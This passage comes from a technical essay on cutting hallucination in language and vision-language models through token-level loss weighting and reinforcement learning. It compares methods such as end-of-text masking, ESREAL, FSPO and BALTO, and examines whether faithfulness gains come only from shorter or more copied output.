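The researchers first checked whether the decision to stop depends on the image. They fed LLaVA-1.5 reference captions and recorded the probability of the end-of-text token at the end of each sentence. Adding noise to the image raised this probability, as expected if there was less left to describe. Placing a second, unrelated image beside the first lowered it, and so did hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption.

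Their change to the loss is small. Wherever the reference continues, they leave the end-of-text token out of the softmax:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k \neq \text{end}} e^{z_k}}$$

The ordinary loss applies at the true end of the caption. Suppose that the model has finished a sentence but the reference continues with "In". The model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.40, "In" 0.30 and all other words together 0.30. Under the ordinary loss, the end-of-text token gets a gradient of +0.40, which pushes its score down. Under the modified loss its gradient is 0, and "In" counts as 0.50 and the other words together as 0.50. The model still learns what to write if it continues, but it is no longer trained at this position to avoid stopping.

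The drawback follows from the same formula. The end-of-text token now gets a direct gradient only at the true end of captions, where the gradient raises its probability. No direct gradient lowers it anywhere else, so the model can learn to stop too early.

Yue and colleagues trained a finished LLaVA-1.5 7B for one more pass over the 23,000 captions with this loss. CHAIR_S fell from 50.0 to 40.2 and average length from 101 to 80, while recall fell only from 77.1 to 75.7. The new captions left out 337 objects that the old ones had mentioned, and 72% of those were invented. Invented objects made up only about 27% of all objects in the original captions (0.90 of 3.35 per caption), so removing objects at random would have eliminated far fewer invented ones. Truncating captions or rewarding early stopping during generation either removed fewer invented objects or lowered recall more.

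The cost was higher when Shen and colleagues used the method to fine-tune models that had not yet learned to write descriptions:

| Model and training examples | Loss | CHAIR_S | Length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, 23,000 | ordinary | 54.2 | 102 | 78.3 |
| LLaVA 7B, 23,000 | modified for stopping | 30.2 | 63 | 69.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B, 23,000 | ordinary | 51.0 | 101 | 76.3 |
| PaliGemma 3B, 23,000 | modified for stopping | 15.8 | 42 | 56.1 |
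| Bunny 8B, 71,000 | ordinary | 44.4 | 350 | 74.4 |
| Bunny 8B, 71,000 | modified for stopping | 40.8 | 312 | 74.5 |

On LLaVA and PaliGemma, CHAIR_S fell far more than with any dependence weights, but the captions were about half as long and no longer mentioned many real objects. FaithScore improved here, from 86.1 to 89.9 on LLaVA. Yue and colleagues saw a similar drop in recall, from 64.8 to 55.9, when they trained the older LLaVA from scratch. Weighting the modified and ordinary losses equally recovered only a little of that drop.

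The two methods are easier to compare on finished models, where the stopping method shortens captions less. After one extra pass on LLaVA 7B, the stopping method gave a CHAIR_S of 41.0, with a caption length of 83 and a recall of 75.0. Using dependence weights to emphasise image-negative tokens gave nearly the same rate of hallucination, with a CHAIR_S of 42.4, but captions were longer, at 98, and recall was higher, at 76.5.

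### Raising the weight of important words

A developer can also leave the doubtful words alone and give extra weight to words that matter. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RG4*, do this for chest X-ray reports, where missing a disease is worse than misdescribing a normal lung. They set the weights as follows:

1. Run CheXbert, a classifier for radiology text, on the reference report to find which of 13 conditions it describes as present or possible.
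2. For each of these conditions, use Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a classifier's output among its input words, to find the words responsible.
3. Keep each word's highest score over all the conditions, and smooth the scores over neighbouring words.
4. If any word in a sentence scores above 0.4, multiply the loss on the whole sentence by 1.75. All other sentences keep a weight of 1.

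In the final model, the weights raised the F1 for diagnoses from 0.556 to 0.585, averaged over four combinations of images and earlier reports. Overlap with the reference reports (BLEU-4) fell from 0.205 to 0.199. F1 rose with the size of the weight and then levelled off, while very high weights lowered BLEU-4 slightly. A moderate increase in weight therefore improved the diagnoses with little loss of overlap.

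The system also has a low hallucination rate, but this comes from its training data rather than the weights. Only 1.5% of its reports on single images mentioned earlier scans, procedures or other things it couldn't have known, compared with 55% to 92% for other open models. Wang and colleagues had used Llama 3 70B to remove such statements from the training reports. An existing model called CXRMate, which they retrained on the edited reports without these weights, had a rate of 1.0% on a similar test.

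CheXbert uses only the report, so the weights emphasize whatever the radiologist diagnosed, whether or not it is visible in the images. One published example suggests a risk like the one with image-positive tokens. Given two views of a patient's chest, the weighted model reported a small pneumothorax (air around the lung), but the radiologist had found no evidence of one. However, the unweighted model missed two of this patient's five diagnoses when given both views and the earlier report.

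Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, raise the loss weight of names and other entities, the same tokens that an entity detector would flag as candidates for masking. They train Llama 2 7B on 10,000 questions, each with an answer and a supporting fact from Wikipedia. The model learns to answer the question directly, to state the fact when given only the question, and to answer when given both. When training it to state the fact, they give a weight of 1.1 to entities in the fact and to the 30 tokens that rank highest in a graph of the model's attention, which shows how strongly the model connects tokens to one another.

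In that task the input contains no source for the fact, so most of the names that get extra weight are unsupported by the definition of faithfulness used for summaries. The method aims at factuality instead and relies on the Wikipedia facts being true. On XSum, the same rule would give extra weight to "Leeds".

FACTOR tests factuality by checking whether a model gives the true continuation of a text a higher probability than several false ones. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.9% for news and from 58.7% to 61.1% for Wikipedia. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share on which the model ranked the best answer first fell from 24.60% to 24.48%, while two other TruthfulQA scores rose by less than a point.

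These changes reflect the whole method, including the extra tasks. Hu and colleagues tested the weights separately only in combination with TruthX, a technique that edits a model's internal activations to make its answers more truthful. With all three tasks and no weights, the model ranked the best answer first on 51.77% of the TruthfulQA questions. Entity weights raised this to 52.26%, while the full scheme, which adds attention-based weights and entity-type labels, scored 51.65%. The gain from entity weights equals four of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Each figure comes from whichever checkpoint scored best during training.

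## Weighting tokens in the model's own answers

A loss weight can act only on words in the reference. Suppose the reference for the bridge story is faithful, "A council has approved a £4 million bridge", but the model writes "Councillors have rejected a £4 million bridge". The word "rejected" isn't in the reference, so it has no weight to lower. Ordinary training makes "rejected" less likely as a side effect of making "approved" more likely, but only after "A council has". The model is never trained to continue from "Councillors have", because the journalist didn't write that.

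Reinforcement learning applies the weights to answers the model writes during training, so the weights can cover any mistake the model currently tends to make.

### Mistakes that appear only in generation

Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes teacher forcing as a "comfort zone" in which the model doesn't learn to detect its own errors, so it builds on them when it generates text.

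The evidence that errors build up in this way is mixed. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the buildup and concluded that models trained with teacher forcing do suffer from it. An earlier paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), prompted a language model with real text, its own text, shuffled words or random words. Under exposure bias, the shuffled and random words should lead to badly distorted continuations, but the results cast doubt on that.

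The most relevant evidence on hallucination comes from machine translation. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) found that exposure bias contributed to hallucinations when models translated unfamiliar kinds of text. Minimum risk training, which scores translations sampled from the model, reduced these hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also cites work in which models hallucinated even though their references hardly diverged from the sources.

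Some of the penalties on summaries and captions described earlier used the models' own text, but the researchers collected it before training. Once training has made "Leeds" less likely, the model may write "York" instead, which the collected text may not contain. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers, so "York" turns up in them and is penalized too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, compared training on correct answers from the starting model with training on correct answers from the current one. Both methods did about equally well at first, but using the current model's answers was clearly better later.

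### The advantage as a signed loss weight

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer $y$, and a program or another model gives it a reward $R(y)$. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The log probability of the answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. In practice, developers replace the reward with an advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better or worse than expected the result was. The loss for one answer is then

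$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the weighted loss from supervised fine-tuning with $A_t$ in place of $w_t$, except that the model wrote $y$ and $A_t$ can be negative. *DeepSeekMath* makes the same comparison by listing each training method's "gradient coefficient", which is 1 for supervised fine-tuning and depends on the reward in reinforcement learning. *LaViDa-R1* (2026) derives a similar common form for several methods.

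A weight of −1 is gradient ascent, which ruined models when researchers applied it freely to fixed texts. It is gentler when the model samples its own answers, because unlikely tokens are rarely sampled. A token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 when it appears, but it appears only about once in a hundred tries, so the average push is about 0.01, about the same as with the unlikelihood loss. The common algorithms also limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability.

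### One score for a whole answer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and every token in the answer gets that value. Say that the model writes eight answers, of which two are fully supported and get a reward of 1, while six contain an unsupported word and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token in the two good answers gets a weight of +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. If one of the six is "Leeds council has approved a £4 million bridge", the word "approved" gets the same penalty as "Leeds".

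Much of this unfairness cancels out. If all eight answers contain "approved" after the same words, its two rewards and six penalties add up to zero. But a supported detail that happens to appear only in faulty answers receives only penalties.

Detailed answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five claims is fully supported 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward therefore teaches the model to make fewer claims. When all eight answers contain an error, their rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

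### Penalising words in captions

An early system with token penalties is ESREAL, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. It needs only images, without captions or labels, and works as follows:

1. The model describes an image, and an image generator draws four new pictures from the description.
2. An object detector looks for each object phrase in a new picture and then in the original. If it finds the object only in the new one, the word gets a penalty of −1.
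3. If it finds the object in both, an image comparison gives the word a penalty between −1 and 0, depending on how much the two regions differ.
4. Position words such as "left" get a penalty if the objects are arranged differently in the two pictures.
5. The end of the caption gets a positive reward for the overall similarity of the pictures.

On LLaVA, this lowered CHAIR_S from 64% to 43% and CHAIR_I from 18% to 12%. CHAIR_S also fell on two other models, from 48% to 35% and from 67% to 62%. In Kim and colleagues' results, coverage (their name for object recall) fell from 45% to 42% on LLaVA and from 36% to 34% on InstructBLIP, and stayed level on the third model, although they write that it improved.

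The token penalties account for most of the reduction. GPT-4V counted an average of 2.42 hallucinations per InstructBLIP caption before training, 1.49 after full training, and 2.26 after training with only the reward for the whole caption. But the penalties don't work well alone, because without the whole-caption reward the model learned to write as little as possible, and its CIDEr score fell from 7.85 to 3.83.

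The third step helps to explain this, because two regions are never exactly alike and so even a correctly named object is penalised. In one published example, "man" gets −0.2 although the image shows a man. If every object word is penalised and none is rewarded, the caption with the smallest total penalty names no objects. The penalties are also noisy. Given an accurate caption and a version with an added error, the system penalised the faulty one more in 78% of cases.

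### Weights for statements and sentences

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether placing the reward more precisely helps, in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*. Their model answers a question, splits its answer into separate statements, and checks each one against Wikipedia passages. The last token of each statement gets a reward if the statement is true and a penalty if it is false or unverifiable. The model also rates how informative each statement is, and each sentence gets an extra reward for informative content, to discourage the model from saying nothing. One comparison version places the feedback at the end of each sentence, and another combines it into one value for the whole answer.

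The table shows the number of correct and incorrect facts per answer on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and the average share of correct statements across three datasets.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B, correct / incorrect | Share correct | Llama 3.1 8B, correct / incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.13 / 4.80 | 63.8% | 4.57 / 2.44 | 63.9% |
| Whole answer | 8.09 / 4.31 | 65.1% | 3.61 / 1.39 | 64.7% |
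| Sentence | 7.88 / 4.18 | 65.5% | 5.27 / 2.22 | 66.9% |
| Statement | 7.30 / 3.66 | 66.8% | 6.23 / 2.10 | 68.6% |

More precise feedback raised the share of correct statements for both models. Qwen improved by saying less. It made 24% fewer incorrect statements but also 20% fewer correct ones, and it answered 59% of biography requests, down from 73%. Llama made more correct statements than before. The models in this study saw only the question, so the results concern factuality.

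*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduces Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which starts with GRPO's advantage for the whole answer, $A_i$, and flips its sign for some sentences. If $A_i$ is positive but a sentence contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get $-A_i$. If $A_i$ is negative but the evidence supports a sentence, its tokens also get $-A_i$, which is now positive. Tokens in all other sentences keep $A_i$.

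This rule has two weaknesses. First, the size of each weight still depends on the whole answer, so a false sentence in an answer with an advantage of 0.1 gets a penalty of only 0.1. Second, the source often neither supports nor contradicts an invented detail. If a summary opens with "Leeds council" and the source doesn't name the city, FSPO would make "Leeds" more likely when the answer is better than average.

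Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its score on a school mathematics test rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Both gains are measured against the model before this training, so they include any improvement ordinary GRPO would have produced. Plots without exact figures show FSPO scoring higher than GRPO, with answers of similar length. In HaluEval, the model judges which of two given answers is correct, so the test doesn't measure how often the model invents things in its own writing.

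A related method, in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), scores reasoning sentence by sentence only if the final answer is right. Otherwise, every token of the reasoning gets the same reward as the answer.

### How BALTO sets its weights

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, drop the whole-answer score and set each token's weight from its own label. The model they train answers questions from supplied documents. They first counted errors in Qwen3-8B's answers to FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, but 94.7% of groups of eight answers included at least one faulty answer. Scoring whole answers would therefore penalise much correct text.

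Training has five steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each question.
2. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, lists the checkable claims in each answer (those involving names, numbers, dates, attributes or relations) and compares them with the documents.
3. For each unsupported claim, it also quotes the shortest piece of text that is wrong. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", that could be just "11.4%". If it can't isolate the error, the whole claim counts as wrong.
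4. Software matches the claims and quotations to tokens and assigns the weights below.
5. The model trains on the answers with these weights and GRPO's limits on each update.

If an answer has $N^-$ unsupported tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the weights are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for an unsupported token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{for any other token} \end{cases}$$

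The correct words inside a faulty claim, such as "total revenue declined by", get 0.

The example answer here has 40 tokens, of which 2 are unsupported, 10 are in supported claims and 28 are neither. The next table compares these weights with the −0.58 that GRPO gave to faulty answers in the example above.

| Tokens | Number | GRPO, each | GRPO, total | BALTO, each | BALTO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
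| Unsupported | 2 | −0.58 | −1.2 | −1 | −2 |
| Supported | 10 | −0.58 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +2 |
| Other | 28 | −0.58 | −16.2 | 0 | 0 |

Only a twentieth of GRPO's penalty falls on the two wrong tokens. BALTO's weights add up to zero, however many supported claims the answer contains. If the answer had 40 supported tokens instead of 10, each would get 0.05 and together they would still get +2, so padding an answer with safe claims doesn't raise its total reward.

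For the same reason, every token in an answer with no errors gets a weight of 0, so the answer contributes nothing to training. If an answer has errors but no supported claims, only the penalties apply. In very poor answers, weights can also fall outside the range of −1 to 1 that the paper describes. For example, if an answer has six unsupported tokens and three supported ones, each supported token would get a weight of 2.

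Li and colleagues say that the balance moves probability from unsupported to supported content. That is only loosely true, because probabilities add up to 1 separately at each position, so raising the probability of "£4" in the middle of a sentence doesn't directly lower that of "Leeds" at the start. A more likely explanation is that all positions share the same parameters. Lowering the probability of one invented figure can make the model less likely to write figures in general, and the positive weights on correct figures counteract this.

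### What the variance theorem assumes

Each update is based on a sample of answers, so its direction varies by chance. Li and colleagues prove that under certain conditions BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log probability of token $t$. The theorem concerns the sum $\sum_t A_t g_t$ for an answer of fixed length $T$, before the algorithm limits the update or divides it by length. It assumes that

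- every token's gradient has the same covariance matrix, although the gradients of different tokens may be correlated;
- the average correlation between pairs of tokens isn't negative.

If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one token's gradient, GRPO's variance is then at least $T\sigma^2$ and BALTO's is at most $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]\,\sigma^2$. The first bound holds because GRPO puts a weight on all $T$ tokens. The second holds because the absolute values of BALTO's weights add up to at most $2N^-$, and the variance can't exceed the square of that sum times $\sigma^2$. BALTO is therefore certain to have the lower variance if

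$$4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$$

With two unsupported tokens in every answer, the left side is 16, so the 40-token answer meets the condition. Longer answers may not, because the left side grows with the square of the number of unsupported tokens. At the 2.77% error rate measured on FinLLM-Eval, a 1,000-token answer would have about 28 unsupported tokens, and the condition would require more than 3,000 tokens. If every answer had that error rate, the guarantee would hold only for answers shorter than about 326 tokens. BALTO's variance may still be lower in longer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

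The result also covers only the variation among answers with the same reward and the same pattern of labels. The paper acknowledges this limit and presents the theorem as motivation, not as a guarantee for the actual training algorithm. In training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients averaged 0.020 in size, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for methods that reward whole answers. This fits the theory, but most of BALTO's weights are zero, so its gradients would be small even if their direction were no more reliable.

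A second theorem shows that GRPO's penalty on a rare faulty answer grows without limit as the model improves. But with eight answers per question, the largest penalty is about −2.6, when one answer is bad and the other seven are good.

### Results against other training methods

Li and colleagues tested BALTO on FinLLM-Eval, RAGTruth and ConFiQA, whose documents contain altered facts that the model should follow anyway. Faithfulness is the share of answers with no unsupported claim. Informativeness is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The combined score is their product. Each cell gives faithfulness, informativeness and the combined score, in percent.

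| Model and training | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 34.6 / – / 34.6 | 40.4 / – / 40.4 | 68.2 / – / 68.2 |
| Supervised, corrected answers | 48.1 / 70.7 / 34.0 | 56.2 / 66.7 / 37.5 | 71.2 / 68.0 / 48.4 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 |
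| FSPO | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 |
| BALTO | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 57.1 / – / 57.1 | 62.2 / – / 62.2 | 80.3 / – / 80.3 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 |
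| FSPO | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 |
| BALTO | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |

(The version of FSPO here takes its reward from the share of correct claims and also treats invented claims as errors, unlike the original rule.)

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in every column and the highest combined score of the trained models. As expected from the arithmetic, the all-or-nothing reward makes the model more faithful on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval but leaves many answers with fewer claims. Rewarding the share of correct claims restores less than half of the lost informativeness, but it needs no token labels. On RAGTruth with the 8B model, it raises the combined score from 49.9 to 67.9, and BALTO's token weights add another 2.1 points. The weights add more on FinLLM-Eval, 6.7 points with the 8B model and 3.2 with the 4B model.

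For the supervised row, the team had the checker correct the untrained 8B model's answers and then trained on the corrected answers with the ordinary loss. Faithfulness rose much less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on fresh answers works better, but it doesn't test reference-based weights, because every token had a weight of 1.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both labelled the training answers and scored the final ones, so these faithfulness scores have the same circularity as the early masking experiments. On RAGTruth, BALTO's 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.3%, but only BALTO's model had trained on that dataset with that checker. The comparison among the reinforcement learning methods is fairer, since they all used the same checker.

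Some independent evidence also favors BALTO. On ConFiQA, where a simple matching rule scored the answers, BALTO raised the 8B model's accuracy from 70.6% to 80.2%, while FSPO lowered it to 66.4%. On the other two datasets, a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared pairs of answers. Its average results favored BALTO over FSPO every time and over the two forms of GRPO in seven of eight cases. The exception was the 4B model on FinLLM-Eval, where GRPO with the share of correct claims as its reward won 57.7% of the comparisons.

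### The untrained model's higher score

In its main claim, the paper compares BALTO only with other trained models. By the paper's own combined score, BALTO training made Qwen3-4B worse overall than the untrained model, lowering the score from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. But it improved Llama 3.1 8B, raising the score from 39.6 to 66.8 on RAGTruth and from 41.9 to 48.4 on FinLLM-Eval.

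However, the measure favours the untrained model, which automatically gets 100% for informativeness because its own answers are the standard. If it answered every question again with fresh random sampling, the new answer would have at least as many claims as the old one in half the cases or somewhat more. Its combined score on RAGTruth could then be as low as 31. So BALTO's informativeness of 56.7% on RAGTruth may not reflect any loss of content, but its 42.1% on FinLLM-Eval probably does.

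The standard may also contain errors. If the untrained model makes twelve claims and three are invented, a trained model that repeats only the nine supported claims has done what the training intended, but it counts as uninformative because nine is fewer than twelve. It would get full marks if it replaced the three invented claims with three irrelevant facts. A direct comparison by DeepSeek-V3.2 between BALTO and the untrained model would have helped settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report one.

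### Changing the weights and the labels

The other experiments vary BALTO's parts. These results are for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval:

| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No positive weights | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Positive weights halved | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Positive weights doubled | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Positive weights fixed at 0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
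| Positive weights fixed at 1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Penalty on whole claims | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| 20% of unsupported tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens mislabelled | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Without positive weights, the model made fewer claims, as ESREAL's captioner did without its reward for the whole caption. Faithfulness also fell, which is harder to explain, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. With fixed positive weights, the model made more claims. At a weight of 1, the worked example would have a total of +10 on supported tokens and −2 on unsupported ones, so training would mostly reward the model for making claims.

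The exact balance is less well established. A fixed weight of 0.3 gives lower faithfulness than a weight of 1 on FinLLM-Eval and RAGTruth, but higher faithfulness on ConFiQA. The paper reports a single figure for each setting and doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Doubling the positive weights lowered the score by only 4.8 points, which could be partly chance. Removing them or penalising whole claims lowered it much more. Penalising the whole claim about revenue also discourages "total revenue declined by", which the model needs to state the correct figure.

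Locating the exact error adds little time. Having the checker identify the wrong words as well as the wrong claims slowed checking by 3.0% and, by the paper's estimate, each training step by about 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that their token-level detector could also supply such rewards.

Methods like this depend on accurate labels. *DeepSeekMath* warns that current algorithms rely fully on their reward signal, and that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps. In the last two rows of the table, wrongly penalising supported tokens did far more damage than missing unsupported ones, but the same 20% error rate affects very different numbers of tokens in the two tests. In the worked example, missing 20% of the unsupported tokens affects 0.4 of a token on average, while mislabelling 20% of the supported ones affects two, so half of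 all penalties fall on supported tokens. The result shows that false alarms are dangerous when supported tokens are the large majority, but not that one false alarm is worse than one miss.

The real labels are more accurate than that. In a check of 90 answers, 30 from each dataset, human annotators assessed the checker at each stage:

| Stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
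| Judging a claim unsupported | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong tokens in it | 94.6% | 89.8% |

About one in five claims the checker labelled unsupported was actually supported, so training penalises some correct details. The recalls multiply to 74%, so roughly a quarter of unsupported tokens are not penalised if the checker finds unsupported claims as readily as supported ones. When the checker misses an entire unsupported claim, the faithfulness score doesn't count that error either. On RAGTruth, where the checker rejected only 1.6% of BALTO's answers, such misses could easily outnumber the false alarms, and the true share of faithful answers may well be lower than 98.4%.

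## Whether faithfulness is bought with shorter or less informative output

A model can score higher on faithfulness without using its source any better. It can do this in four ways, shown here with invented summaries of the bridge story.

| Way to raise the score | Summary | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Say less | "Councillors approve bridge." | the price and the timing |
| Copy more | "Councillors voted on Tuesday to approve a new £4 million bridge over the river." | rewording and condensing |
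| Be vague | "Officials have taken a decision on a local project." | nearly everything |
| Leave out true knowledge | "A council has approved a £4 million bridge." | the city, if the model really knows it |

All four summaries are perfectly faithful, so a faithfulness score can't distinguish a model that has learned one of these habits from one that reads the source more carefully. The loss of content can be large. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. On RAGTruth, the share of fully faithful answers rose from 40.4% to 52.4%, but only 11.6% of the answers contained at least as many claims as the model's answers before this training.

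Each habit needs its own check. Counting claims doesn't detect vagueness, because "costs several million pounds" counts as one claim, just as "costs £4 million" does. Measuring object recall and length doesn't detect copying.

### Two captions of one picture

Suppose a picture contains ten objects. One caption names ten objects, two of which aren't there. Another names five, all of them real.

| Caption | Objects named | Invented | Error rate (CHAIR_I) | Recall |
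|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Short | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The short caption avoids two errors but names three fewer real objects. Whether it is the better caption depends on how much an invented object matters to its user.

To test whether the model behind the short caption is more accurate or just briefer, we can compare its caption with the long one after deleting five of the long caption's objects at random. On average, this leaves four real objects and one invented one, so the error rate stays at 20% and recall falls to 40%. The short caption has a lower error rate and higher recall than this, so it is more than a cut-down version of the long one.

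CHAIR_S, the share of captions with any invented object, is easier to lower without making the model better at identifying what is in a picture. Random deletion removes both invented objects 22% of the time, so over many captions like the long one, CHAIR_S would fall from 100% to 78%.

Results from the end-of-text method, which stops penalising a model for predicting the end of the text early, show how closely these numbers can follow output length. Shen and colleagues tested the method in five settings. The table gives the changes from ordinary training, in points except for length.

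| Model and training examples | Length | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 8B, 71,000 | −11% | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| LLaVA 13B, 23,000 | −29% | −15.2 | −2.2 | −5.4 |
| LLaVA 7B, 23,000 | −39% | −24.0 | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| LLaVA 7B, 150,000 | −46% | −32.6 | −7.8 | −11.8 |
| PaliGemma 3B, 23,000 | −58% | −35.2 | −8.8 | −20.2 |

The more the captions shrank, the fewer errors they contained and the more real objects they missed. But CHAIR_I also fell, which means the captions lost a larger share of their invented objects than of their real ones. An estimate from CHAIR_I and recall is that LLaVA 7B, when trained on 23,000 examples, named about 43% fewer invented objects and 12% fewer real ones. Its captions became more accurate per object, but by much less than CHAIR_S suggests.

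### Comparing summarisers at the same level of copying

Deleting objects at random served as a control because it was a simple way to make the old output as short as the new. A fair test of any method needs a similar control, in which some simple change makes an ordinarily trained model output less or copy more. The test should then check whether the new method is more faithful than that model at the same level of output or copying.

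Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues built such a control for copying in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021). They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the source. Their two datasets were Gigaword and WikiHow, which pairs paragraphs of how-to articles with one-sentence summaries. They avoided XSum because so many of its references contain unsupported words.

They sorted the training references by coverage, split them into four groups, and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group with the ordinary loss. For 200 articles per dataset, three people judged whether each model's summary was faithful. The faithfulness score is the percentage of "faithful" votes.

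| Training references | Gigaword: coverage / faithfulness | WikiHow: coverage / faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with least copying | 50.3 / 71.8 | 67.8 / 81.3 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 / 79.5 | 76.2 / 85.3 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 / 86.7 | 80.4 / 87.6 |
| Quarter with most copying | 86.9 / 89.2 | 91.1 / 90.2 |

(The paper prints the two WikiHow columns the other way round, but its other results only make sense in this order.)

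Plotting the four pairs of scores gives a curve that shows how much faithfulness a developer can get at each level of copying, or coverage, without any special method. A new method counts as an improvement only if its faithfulness is above the curve at the same coverage. Ladhak and colleagues call this effective faithfulness.

They tested loss truncation and Goyal and Durrett's detector mask in this way. In the next table, the third number in each cell is the curve's height at that coverage, estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest control models.

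| Method | Gigaword: coverage / faithfulness / curve | WikiHow: coverage / faithfulness / curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, all references | 76.1 / 83.3 / 87.1 | 82.8 / 86.9 / 88.2 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 / 87.2 / 87.8 | 84.9 / 87.8 / 88.7 |
| Detector mask | 78.2 / 86.3 / 87.5 | 84.2 / 88.8 / 88.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 / 84.2 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 87.8 / 86.7 |

Compared with ordinary training, both methods made the summaries more faithful and made the model copy more. Loss truncation was below the curve on both datasets. The mask was below it on Gigaword and 0.3 points above it on WikiHow. That 0.3-point difference is not evidence of an advantage, because with 200 articles, each score could easily be off by 2 points.

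In one published example, the model trained with loss truncation copied more of its source's wording than the ordinary model did. The source, a WikiHow paragraph, included an instruction to thoroughly describe "any people who take part in your study". The ordinary model's summary was "Describe who is involved in the study", while the loss truncation model's was "Describe people who take part in your study". In another example, about dehydration, the ordinary model wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", while the loss truncation model wrote only "Drink plenty of water".

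Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from copying. I don't think their numbers support quite that much.

On Gigaword, loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points and faithfulness by 3.8. The curve rises so gently in this region that the extra coverage would account for only 0.6 points of the faithfulness gain. Most of the gain made up for the ordinary model's shortfall, since that model was already well below the curve. The model trained on the third quarter of the references copied less than the ordinary model and was still more faithful, with a quarter of the data.

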